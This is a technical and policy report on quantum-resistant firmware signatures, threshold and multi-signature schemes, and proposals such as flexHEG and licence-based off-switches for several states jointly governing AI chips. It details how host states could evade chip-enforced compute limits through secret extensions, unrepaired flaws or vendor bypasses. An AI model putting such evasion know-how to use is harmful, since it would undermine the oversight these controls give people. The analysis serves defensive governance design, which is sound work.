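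The NSA rules allow three quantum-resistant methods for signing firmware. LMS and XMSS build signatures from a hash function, and ML-DSA uses a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. New equipment for national security systems must support the approved methods from 1 January 2027, unless the agency makes an exception. Equipment that cannot support them must be phased out by the end of 2030, and using the approved methods becomes mandatory a year later. In March 2026 the agency's Morgan Stern told a conference not to expect major changes to the list, and Stern (2026) gives the same three methods.

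These rules don't bind other countries or ordinary commercial customers. But a company that sells chips to the Pentagon is unlikely to design a separate root of trust for everyone else, so the American list will probably influence what a treaty can use. An executive order of June 2026 also set a timetable for the rest of the federal government. Among its first requirements, each agency must name within 30 days someone to lead its migration (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives 2031 as the deadline for the transition.

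The research organisation MITRE found that quantum-resistant key exchange was already shipping in products while signatures lagged (Ivezic, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, 2026). On 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to quantum-resistant cryptography and warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, 2026). The agency also cited recent disclosures by AI companies, although a separate joint statement said AI's advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography (EconoTimes, *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026).

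### Keys that can sign only once

LMS and XMSS are attractive because they depend on little besides a sound hash function, but they are difficult to use because each consists of many small keys that can safely sign only one file apiece.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a file's hash has just two digits, each between 0 and 15. For each digit, the signer takes a secret random number, hashes it 15 times in a row and publishes the last result. To sign the digit 3, the signer reveals the result after three hashes. The verifier hashes that 12 more times and compares it with the published value. A forger who has seen the third result can calculate the fourth, but not the second.

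A forger could therefore raise a digit but not lower it. To prevent raising, the signer also signs a checksum that falls whenever a digit rises. The checksum adds up how far each digit is below 15, the largest possible digit. For the hash (3, 12), it is 12 + 3 = 15, or (0, 15) in base 16, and the signer signs these two digits on two further chains. Raising either digit of the hash would lower the checksum, so the forger would have to lower at least one checksum digit, which requires going backwards on its chain. The forger therefore can't use one signature to sign a different hash.

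Now the signer uses the same key for the hash (10, 2). The checksum is 5 + 13 = 18, or (1, 2) in base 16. On each chain, the forger can start from the lower of the two revealed positions, which gives 3, 2, 0 and 2. It can then sign 160 of the 256 possible hashes, including (8, 8), whose checksum is (0, 14). Real hashes are much longer, so a forger would have to try many variants of a malicious file to find one whose hash it can sign, but a computer can do this quickly.

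LMS arranges its one-time keys in a hash tree like the ones in transparency logs, and the root of the tree is the public key. A tree with 20 levels provides 1,048,576 signatures. The signer has to keep a counter and never use the same number twice. NSA recommends keeping the counter in hardware, such as an HSM, and requires backup procedures that prevent reuse. Otherwise, a module restored from an old backup would resume from an old counter value and could use the same keys again.

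Sharing the key makes the counter much harder to protect. Suppose five states share an LMS key under a 3-of-5 rule. States A, B and C use one-time key 17 to sign an urgent repair. C then joins D and E, who haven't heard about the repair, and the three use key 17 again to sign a routine release. Both files are harmless and had a proper quorum, but C, or anyone else who obtains the two signatures, can forge a third signature without any other state's approval.

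### Separate ranges for separate groups

One remedy is to give each signer its own range of one-time keys. Two backup sites could each take half the keys and never use the same one. In a quorum, however, a state that held its own range could sign alone.

The states can instead give each group of signers its own range of one-time keys. A 3-of-5 rule has ten groups of three, so a tree with 1,024 keys gives each group 102, enough for four releases a year for 25 years. All three members of a group must take part in every signature, so one honest member with a reliable counter can prevent a key from being reused.

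The group also has to split each one-time key. A dealer can do this by using exclusive-or to combine every value on every chain with a random number from each member, then publishing the results. To sign a file, each member reveals only the random numbers for the positions that the file's hash selects. With the 24-byte hashes that the NSA recommends and chains of 255 steps, LMS needs 26 chains. The published table takes 26 × 256 × 24 = 159,744 bytes for each one-time key, or about 164 megabytes for all 1,024. The full table is easy to store, and the chip doesn't need it.

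The dealer is the weak point, because it knows every value on every chain. Several states could calculate the chains jointly without a dealer, but hash functions are very awkward to compute on split data. NIST lists two teams working on hash-based signatures in its threshold project, Haystack and TALH.

In the multi-tree versions of LMS and XMSS, a top tree certifies a separate tree for each HSM. This would suit several sites, but each site could then sign alone. SLH-DSA, another hash-based method, needs no counter but has much longer signatures. The NSA rules exclude all these methods from national security systems.

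### Splitting an ML-DSA key

An ML-DSA key can sign any number of times. In its guidance, the NSA considers ML-DSA a reasonable choice where a distributed system signs software, but it lists threshold signatures among the techniques with no generally approved solution.

An ML-DSA signature resembles a Schnorr signature, with long lists of small numbers in place of single large ones. The signer picks a random list *y*, multiplies it by a public matrix and rounds the result. The signer then hashes the rounded result together with the file to get the challenge *c*. The answer is *y* + *cs*, where *s* is part of the private key. Answers with unusually large entries would reveal something about *s*, so the signer discards them and starts again. ML-DSA-87, the version the NSA requires, takes nearly four attempts on average.

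Both the rounding and the discarded attempts make signing harder when there are several holders. Suppose two holders have the numbers 14 and 17 and must round down to the nearest ten. If each rounds separately, the results add up to 20, but the true total of 31 rounds down to 30. The holders need to find the carried ten without showing each other their numbers. They also need to discard a failed attempt without learning what was in it.

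Cryptographers have tried several ways round this. One is to hide the secrets with a lot of random noise. This works for any number of holders, but *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) puts the resulting signatures at about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the normal size, so a standard chip would reject them. Mithril, one of the schemes in NIST's project, produces standard signatures but is designed for at most six holders, which would be enough for five states. According to the January paper, no earlier scheme covered thresholds from 9 to 32 with normal signatures and a practical success rate.

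*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) removes the limit on the number of holders and still produces signatures that an unmodified chip accepts. The faster version takes one round of messages but relies on a processor's protected enclave, a kind of hardware that researchers extracted keys from in 2025. Rival states would need the other version, which takes two rounds after the preparations and assumes that most holders are honest. Kao and Chang wrote a working implementation for all three sizes of ML-DSA.

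They also proved that if a competing scheme reveals the plain sum of the holders' random lists, an attacker can recover the key after about 2<sup>30</sup> signatures, roughly a billion. A treaty body that signed a few firmware releases a year would never come near that number, and a factory that certified a million chips a year would take about a thousand years to reach it. Speed hardly matters for firmware either. A more serious concern is that these schemes are new, and the wallet failures of 2023 involved threshold schemes that cryptographers had studied for longer.

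### Counting standard signatures instead

A multi-signature list avoids nearly all of this, because each state signs with its own ordinary key. The main drawback is size, since each additional signature is sent with the firmware. For a 3-of-5 rule, the sizes in bytes are as follows.

| | LMS with 2<sup>20</sup> one-time keys | ML-DSA-87 | SLH-DSA, smallest signature at the highest security level |
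|---|---|---|---|
| One signature | 1,140 | 4,627 | 29,792 |
| Three signatures | 3,420 | 13,881 | 89,376 |
| Five public keys | 240 | 12,960 | 320 |
| Needs a counter | Yes | No | No |
| Allowed by the NSA for firmware | Yes | Yes | No |

Three ML-DSA-87 signatures would add about 0.14% to a ten-megabyte firmware image. The five public keys could also come with the image, and the chip would store a 48-byte hash of them.

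The list also solves the counter problem for LMS. Each state has its own tree and counter, so no state needs to know what the others have signed. If state C reuses a one-time key, a forger can forge C's signature but still needs two more. Each state can also buy an HSM that already supports the standard method.

For a chip still being designed, a list therefore seems the better choice, if the designers keep the counting code short and test it thoroughly. Threshold signatures remain useful where a chip has room for only one key, as with Caliptra's owner key. They also remain useful for the many older chips that check a single RSA signature, for which Shoup's scheme is adequate until quantum computers can break RSA.

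LMS and ML-DSA both let the signer choose a random value, so they lack basic RSA's protection against subliminal channels. This matters more for attestations that chips send abroad every day than for a few public firmware signatures, which each state can make on equipment it trusts.

### Algorithms from a rival's standards body

A list would also let states use different algorithms. China has its own standards, including the SM2 signature and the SM3 hash function, and in February 2025 a Chinese standards institute invited proposals for new quantum-resistant methods. A Chinese official might reasonably hesitate to rely on a method from the NSA's list, as an American official would with a Chinese method.

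Such fears have a precedent. Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard random number generator. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) assesses how easily a dishonest authority could choose weak elliptic curves that still passed the public's checks.

The best-known suspicion concerned the curves that NIST published for ECDSA in 2000. Each curve depends on a constant, which its designers derived by hashing a number called a seed. Hashing prevents a designer from picking the constant directly, but someone who knew of a secret class of weak curves could have tried different seeds until one produced a weak curve. The NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. According to one story, NSA employee Jerry Solinas made them by hashing a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise, then forgot the wording.

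In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* showed that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda wrote a separate program that reproduced them (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The seed for P-256, the most widely used curve, came from a run started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

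This rules out the most specific theory of how the NSA might have cheated. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a technique that needed 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed, or 2<sup>70</sup> possibilities. Even if the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it would have had only about a billion choices, or 30 bits. The generator also produced about as many valid seeds that nobody published. Valsorda found no good explanation for this, but the allowance of 16 curves more than covers any extra choice those seeds gave the NSA.

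The suspicion about a few numbers, which were probably chosen in minutes, took 26 years to clear up. States that need new constants for a treaty could prevent a similar dispute by each committing to a random number, then revealing all the numbers together and hashing the result. As long as one state chose its number honestly, the others could influence the outcome only by refusing to reveal theirs and forcing a fresh start.

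An algorithm can also prove weak even when everyone involved is honest. Researchers at Anthropic used the AI model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No system in use depended on HAWK, but Kettle, a team in NIST's threshold project, has proposed a way to split HAWK keys.

If all five states signed with ML-DSA, one mathematical discovery could let an attacker forge all five signatures. A rule that required at least one LMS signature and one ML-DSA signature among the three would withstand the failure of either method, much as Simmons's channels in series would have. A threshold key lacks this protection because all its holders share one algorithm.

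However, each additional algorithm needs its own checking code in the chip's root of trust. In its guidance, the NSA similarly objects to combining algorithms, on the grounds that more products fail because of implementation or configuration errors than because of broken mathematics. Using two algorithms that every state has examined would probably be safer than using five that are each favoured by a different state.

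## Proposals for AI chips governed by several states, 2024 to 2026

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) is the most detailed plan for putting AI chips under the joint control of several states. Petrie and Aarne developed it in 2025 from a concept by the researcher David Dalrymple, in reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. The plan pairs each AI chip with a small guarantee processor, which monitors the chip's computations, checks them against a set of rules and can stop them. The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough of the states in the agreement have signed them.

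One such rule might require the chips to stop any training run that reaches 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A large run uses thousands of chips, so no chip can enforce the limit from its own count. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip whose work could have influenced its data, and sends the whole log along with any data it passes on. The receiver compares this log with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip. A single running total would count some operations twice whenever results returned to a chip that had already contributed to them. If one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and returns it, the first chip would add 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the correct total is 3,000. For a million chips, the log takes up about 30 megabytes.

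Petrie and Aarne wanted the hardware ready by 2027. They estimated that if manufacturers built it into the AI chips themselves, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development. They therefore favoured putting the guarantee processor in the network card, a separate component that carries data between chips, and enclosing the equipment in a case that reveals tampering or disables the chip in response.

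### How the guarantee processor counts signatures

The guarantee processor stores a list of authorised signers, their public keys, and the number of signatures, *k*, that new firmware must carry.

1. It computes the hash of the firmware.
2. It takes a signature and looks up the signer's name. If the name is not on the list, it ignores the signature.
3. If it has already counted that signer, it ignores the signature as well.
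4. Otherwise it checks the signature against the hash with the signer's public key. If the signature is valid, it counts the signer.
5. It repeats this until it has counted *k* signers, and then accepts the firmware. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the firmware.

This is a multi-signature list. Step 3 prevents one state from reaching a quorum by attaching its own signature three times. But the procedure compares names, not keys, so the list must never contain the same key under two names.

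The states sign a hash of the firmware file, so the signature protects only what is inside the file. The file needs to include the version number, or someone could relabel an old release with a known security hole as the newest one. It also needs to include the type of device, because states might well let laboratory boards run firmware with the counting switched off, and nobody should be able to load that firmware onto chips in a data centre. The expiry date needs to be in the file too, since a host could otherwise grant itself more time. It would also be prudent to include the kind of decision the signature approves, so that nobody can pass off consent to a three-month extension as consent to new rules.

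An update can change who signs the next one. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for some changes than for others, which is risky if the list of signers can be changed with fewer signatures. If new rules need four signatures out of five but changing the list needs only three, three states could remove the other two, lower *k* to 3 and pass any rule they wanted. Changing the list must therefore require at least as many signatures as any other change.

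The same applies to the number *k* and to the code that counts the signatures. If that code is part of the firmware, anyone who can replace the firmware can change how it counts them. Then only narrow changes, such as moving a limit within fixed bounds, can safely require fewer signatures.

### Unanimous updates that expire

Aarne and Petrie propose a simple starting arrangement. A handful of major states or blocs act as approvers, and each must sign new firmware. The manufacturer loads the approvers' public keys when it assembles the device. Smaller states could form a bloc that acts as one approver. Each release contains an expiry date, perhaps three months away, and the device locks if that date passes without a new release. If the approvers cannot agree on a new release, a majority can extend the current one.

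If firmware had no expiry date, owners who disliked new rules could decline to install the version that contained them. This would defeat an agreement that relied on the chips to enforce the rules, but it would be tolerable if the agreement only required states to report what their chips did, because the attestation would show which version was running. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about a month at first, while engineers are still finding bugs, and longer ones once the firmware is stable. If AI began to change very quickly, the approvers could shorten them again.

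Petrie and Aarne describe another way to force updates, in which the chip periodically needs a new licence that specifies the oldest firmware version allowed. The licence can arrive by any route, so the chip does not need an internet connection. An owner can ignore new rules until the current licence runs out. Shorter licences reduce this delay but create more work for the owner. The chip also needs a trustworthy clock. If it counted its own working cycles instead of days, an owner could leave chips idle and save up the permitted time.

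### Vetoes and the threat of a shutdown

Unanimity protects each approver from the others. Aarne and Petrie warn that if a controlling group could make the rules, it might slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly in one state, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. But under unanimity, the government least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can be, and each additional approver makes it more likely that one of them is hardly worried. More approvers also take longer to agree, which matters in a field that changes within months.

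A *k*-of-*n* vote would let a large majority overrule a single objector. Some states might want this to stop one country from gathering too much power, and they might accept the risk of being outvoted if they couldn't tell who the target would be. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for enough votes to block new rules alone, which would make each major state's approval necessary. They put that number at *n* − *k*, but blocking a rule takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes.

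If firmware releases expire, a state can threaten to stop AI computing everywhere by refusing to sign the next one. Normally, carrying out the threat would hurt that state as much as its rivals. The threat is dangerous when the state has secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, because it could keep computing while everyone else's chips locked.

Because an extension needs only a majority of approvers, no single approver can threaten to shut the chips down by refusing to sign, but a group can. With three approvers, an extension takes two signatures, so any two can use this threat to make demands of the third. If one signature were enough, no group could shut the chips down over another approver's objection, but any approver could keep the old rules in force indefinitely.

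Some people would keep the veto on purpose, because a country that is behind in AI has few ways to slow down a leader, and the power to stop everyone's chips would give it a strong bargaining position. Aarne and Petrie think this might be most feasible if the veto covered only chips used for research and development. Chips that run existing AI systems, particularly critical ones, would have standing permission to continue.

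### Secret extensions and urgent repairs

If five states agree on version 8, which is stricter than version 7, but one signature is enough to extend version 7, any one of them could secretly sign an extension for its own data centres. The chips there would keep running under the old rules, and nothing in them would show that version 8 exists.

Requiring more signatures makes this harder. If an update takes *k* signatures and an extension takes *e*, at least *k* + *e* − *n* of the *n* states must have signed both. If all five states must sign an update and three must sign an extension, three governments would have to break their word together. Chips could also attest to the version they run, and rollback protection would stop an owner from showing an inspector version 8 and then returning to an earlier version. An owner could still hide chips by claiming they had disappeared in transit.

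Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key in a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures and cannot produce two that conflict. They leave the details to further research, and each state would have to trust the other states' signing machines. A public log with independent witnesses looks simpler. If chips accepted an extension only with proof that it was in the log, a state could still sign an extension but would find it hard to keep it secret.

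Security flaws make unanimity harder to sustain. If engineers found a flaw that let an owner switch off the limit on training, most states would want to repair it within days. But a state already exploiting the flaw could withhold its signature, leaving its rivals bound by rules it had escaped. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of falling so far behind could make jointly enforced rules unacceptable to many important states.

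If a smaller group could sign complete firmware repairs, it could also change the number of signatures required. It would be safer to give that group a few switches that can only restrict the chip, for example by turning off the faulty function until every approver has examined a proper repair. Three states could still abuse these switches by turning off a function that a fourth depended on. To limit this, the treaty could require each switch to reset after a week or two unless the remaining approvers confirmed its use.

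### Permissions that no update can remove

An expired chip could keep running under what Aarne and Petrie call a baseline ruleset, a minimum of permitted computation that no later update can take away. The ruleset might let a small group of chips with a slow outside connection run anything, and it might permanently allow certain AI models that the approvers had once judged safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. It would prevent governments from using the system to suppress small models everywhere, and states might accept majority voting more readily if losing a vote did not shut down their computers.

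Choosing the baseline is difficult because a generous one undermines the rules and a very limited one is little better than a lockdown. Petrie and Aarne point out that if the fallback version has a security flaw, the approvers cannot repair it without the owners' cooperation. Early versions of the hardware probably couldn't support a baseline at all. A major power would also be unlikely to regard permission to run small models as compensation for being shut out of frontier research.

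Another proposal is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become looser. The states could achieve this by never forcing an update, since owners would then install only releases that benefited them. This would protect owners from later demands, such as a requirement to report to a foreign server. But nobody could add a restriction after discovering a new danger or make owners fix a flaw, so the first version would have to be very strict.

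Aarne and Petrie can imagine governments accepting this after a serious AI accident. The first rules might ban every computation above a moderate size, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned what was safe. Better algorithms would gradually weaken even these rules by letting developers build dangerous systems with computations below the limit.

### Two rival blocs and a neutral state

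The effect of a quorum depends on how the signers are allied. Suppose there are five signers, with A1 and A2 in one bloc, B1 and B2 in a rival bloc, and a neutral state N. Firmware version 7 limits training runs to 10<sup>26</sup> operations and expires on 31 March. Bloc A proposes lowering the limit to 10<sup>25</sup> in version 8. Bloc B, which has the larger data centres, objects.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, bloc A only has to persuade N. Once the three have signed version 8, bloc B has too few votes to stop it or to extend version 7. Bloc B's chips will then lock after 31 March unless it installs the new version. The three could also remove B1 and B2 from the list of signers. If N changed sides, bloc B could do the same to bloc A. Both blocs would therefore have reason to win N over, bribe it or steal its key.

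Under a 4-of-5 rule, bloc A and N together have three signatures, one too few. Each bloc has a veto, but N does not, because the two blocs can reach four without it. If one signer loses its key, the other four can still sign, including to add a new key to the list. Until they add one, each of the four has a veto. A bloc's veto also depends on its members acting together, since B1 could join A1, A2 and N to outvote B2.

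| Signatures needed for new firmware | Bloc A together with N | One bloc alone | N alone | After the loss of one key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Can overrule bloc B | Can neither sign nor block | Can neither sign nor block, but decides between the blocs | Any three of the other four can sign |
| 4 of 5 | Cannot sign | Can block | Cannot block | The other four can sign if they all agree |
| 5 of 5 | Cannot sign | Can block | Can block | Nobody can sign |

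Extensions matter more under 4-of-5 because the blocs will often fail to agree on new rules. If three signatures are enough to extend version 7, either bloc can keep the chips running with N's help, and neither can shut them down without N. If two were enough, each bloc could extend the old rules forever, and version 8 would bind only the states that chose to install it.

A rule requiring signatures from three of five states suits states that decide independently. With two firm blocs, requiring four signatures seems more realistic, because a major power is unlikely to leave its AI industry to the judgement of one neutral government. However, a four-signature rule lets either bloc prevent the repair of a flaw that it is exploiting.

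A chip that counts separate signatures could apply a more precise rule, such as any three signatures with at least one from each bloc. Each bloc would keep its veto, and the group could still sign after losing two keys, unless both belonged to the same bloc. But bloc A would need only one disloyal or hacked signer in bloc B to satisfy the rule, while under 4-of-5 it would also need N.

### Enforcing the rules or only reporting on them

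These disputes are sharpest when chips enforce the rules. Aarne and Petrie also consider agreements in which chips only report what they have done, and the states respond to violations by other means. They compare the two with a simple model of a race between two powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth *w*, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the chance that the first side to break the agreement would win a race that didn't, neither side gains by breaking it as long as

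*w*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1.

With *w* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, the agreement holds if *p* is below about 0.74. If the powers valued winning at twice the status quo, *p* would have to be below 0.56. These inputs are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them, but the model does show that an agreement should be designed to limit the head start of whoever breaks it first.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that reporting probably protects against cheating better than having the chips enforce the rules. Under a reporting agreement, a state can respond as soon as it discovers that the other is cheating, because its own chips are unrestricted. If the chips enforced the rules, a state that had secretly prepared a way around them could gain a lead while its rival was still trying to unlock its own hardware. However, a reporting agreement could collapse more suddenly, since both sides would already have large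 numbers of unrestricted chips.

An agreement based on reports does not need expiry dates or licences. Without them, a state cannot stop anyone's chips by refusing to sign an update. The states would still need joint control of the firmware that produces the reports.

### Licence keys in thousands of places

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by Petrie (2025), describes a different use for a shared key, which is to sign the licences a chip needs to operate. The key does not affect what the chip computes. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks, spread across the chip, each check for a licence separately.

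1. A security block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it out through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid for that number only, so nobody can reuse an old one.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry, and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing some small but essential job, such as directing data to the right part of the chip.

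The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100. The main design stores no secret on the chip, so an attacker has none to extract.

Petrie suggests that several independent parties should have to cooperate to use the licence key, so that one theft would not unlock every chip. Petrie does not settle who they should be, but mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement as options. Petrie also warns that destroying all copies of the key would permanently disable the chips, and recommends backups in several places. Storing shares of a threshold key would provide some protection against loss without putting the whole key in any one place.

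Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials with smart cards could not approve these one by one, so the quorum would have to consist of machines, one run by each state, that signed automatically according to some policy. Whoever controlled enough of those machines would control the chips. A blocking group could also have an effect much sooner than with firmware, because Petrie's licences last only days, while a firmware release lasts three months.

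Aarne and Petrie mention an arrangement in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough to keep a chip running. A chip would stop only if all of them refused, so no state could use licences to blackmail another. But any one of them could also keep a data centre running that all the others wanted to close.

### A council of two and a jointly checked data centre

Other plans rely more on institutions and inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Members would locate existing AI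 chips, track new ones and check how their owners used them.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members. They expect other powerful states to join, but want changes to the terms to require only a few parties, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Aarne and Petrie think a large and varied group of approvers protects against abuse but slows decisions. If chips accepted the council's decisions only when both of its first two members had signed them, the council would have the weaknesses of any 2-of-2 rule.

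*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small data centres and that treaties may have to cover secret military uses. It finds that states could not verify compliance with rules for data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. One of its schemes would place special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and create a separate data centre that all sides had checked, where they could run computations on confidential data.

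Separate verification hardware would reduce the need to trust the AI chip's vendor, because that hardware could come from another supplier. But most such hardware runs firmware, and the states would still have to decide who could sign it. The separate data centre would also need a host country and would face the same risk of seizure as the two sites that hold the DNS root key.

### Control by the exporting state alone

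The main alternative to shared custody is for the country that exports the chips to keep control of them. This needs no treaty, and no rival can block a security fix. The vendor already holds the keys and is subject to that country's courts. Smuggling gives the exporter an immediate reason to act. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and reports growing interest among American policymakers in checking where chips are. An exporter can do this without its rival's approval, and a rival that wants the smuggled chips would be a poor choice of co-signer.

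Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American export controls alone will largely fail to hold China back. Smugglers evade them, and developers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek have learned to do more with less computing power. The article recommends stronger cooperation among allies and controls at several levels, including on access to AI models through the cloud. Its argument against relying on chip controls would count against a shared key almost as much as against one held by a single state.

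A better argument for sharing is that under exporter control, Washington may learn where an American chip is, but Beijing learns nothing it can rely on about the chips in American data centres. An agreement that limits both sides needs evidence that both will accept. Buyers who distrust the exporter can also turn to other chips, which the exporter's keys do not control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of NVIDIA's H200 chips, which it could buy under licence, as it tried to build up its own industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

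### Government positions in 2026

No government is known to have adopted shared signing for AI chips. ARIA funded research but did not commit Britain to a policy. In the United States, Congress is moving towards control by the exporter. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The three bills were not yet law on 4 December.

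The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of NVIDIA Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict exports of chip-making machines. The Chip Security Act comes closest to the subject of signing keys, because it would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill text that a House committee approved in March. The required mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and regular audits would also count. The Commerce Secretary would have a year to impose the requirement, after consulting the secretaries of state, defence and energy. The quoted provisions give no role to the importing country. If the Commerce Department chose a firmware mechanism for NVIDIA's chips, NVIDIA would presumably sign the firmware.

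NVIDIA appears able to meet the act's tracking requirements. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, said the company's representatives had told him privately that they could, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The industry association to which NVIDIA belongs had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Faisal reports that NVIDIA has also announced that it will require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for American government audits.

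The talks between the United States and China have dealt with other matters. In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, although Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Before the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting he announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report on the results mentions no joint control of chips or their keys. The week of the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced American chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

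## What split keys leave in the designer's hands

If a treaty requires four of five states to sign new firmware, the chip itself has to enforce the rule by counting the signatures and rejecting any file with too few. The vendor designs the part of the chip that does this and may, on purpose or by accident, build in a design bypass, which lets someone get round the signature check. The five states could then guard their keys perfectly and still have no control over what the chip runs.

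### The Clipper chip and its two agencies

The Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993, had this weakness. The NSA had designed it to encrypt telephone calls while leaving the police a way to listen. Each chip contained its own 80-bit key. The government used exclusive-or to split a copy of that key into two numbers, and gave one to NIST and the other to a division of the Treasury Department. The police would need legal authority for a wiretap and then both numbers, so this was a proper 2-of-2 rule.

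With each call, the chip sent a block of data. Police who had the chip's key could use this block to recover the key for that call. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a caller could get the chip's full encryption while sending a block that was useless to the police. Both numbers were still secret and neither agency had been bribed, but the chip did not ensure that callers sent a block the police could use.

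The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes the Clipper flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the government's backdoor. Blaze's result was closer to the opposite, because it helped callers keep the government out. The Center, which opposes the Chip Security Act, also reports that only one commercial phone ever included Clipper.

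Like a caller with a Clipper phone, a state that hosts AI chips under a treaty has physical possession of the hardware, time to experiment with it and a reason to avoid the rule it enforces.

### What a joint review would have to examine

The fixed start-up code makes the first signature check. If the vendor wrote an exception into this code, it would apply before any jointly signed file runs, so the states' signatures could not prevent its use or repair it. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the start-up code of iPhones from the 4S to the X, and no update could remove it. The states' best defence is to read the vendor's start-up code, which is usually short, before the factory makes the chips, and then confirm that the finished chips contain the same code.

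A chip might also accept a key that the vendor has not disclosed, as the PKfail computers accepted test keys. Whoever held that key could sign firmware alone. Inspectors can read the stored keys out of sample chips, but a key built into the circuitry would not be among them, so they would also have to find every place in the design where a signature check gets its key. They would have to check empty slots for future keys too, because anyone able to fill one could add their own key.

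Shared signing can give the states more control over debugging and factory modes. Engineers need these modes to find defects, and repair workshops may need them years later. The designers can make the chip open them only after it receives a permission signed with a key that the quorum holds. The chip should also erase its device key before opening them, so that it cannot attest as a normal chip while someone is changing its memory. Reviewers would still have to confirm that nothing else opens these modes.

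The signature check itself can be faulty. Processors load small corrections to their own behaviour, called microcode, and AMD signs the microcode for its chips. In February 2025 AMD and Google disclosed a defect in the check that let someone with full control of a machine's software load microcode AMD had never signed. AMD's private key was safe, so splitting it among five states would not have prevented this.

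AMD repaired the check with updates, but the oldest affected processors had been on sale since 2017. A host that wanted to exploit the defect could skip the update, though its rivals could refuse attestations from the old version. Reviewers could catch crude mistakes by testing the check with thousands of invalid signatures, but subtle ones like AMD's require experts to study the method itself.

Weak random numbers are harder to notice. If the designer can predict the numbers a chip uses to make its device key, they can calculate that key without opening the chip. Statistical tests would not help much in detecting this, because predictable numbers can look random.

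Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA promoted and NIST standardised in 2006, came under suspicion for this reason. In 2007 two Microsoft engineers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that made its output predictable. Aarne and Petrie call the idea that it was deliberately weakened speculation, but most cryptographers came to believe it after 2013 press reports based on leaked NSA documents. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

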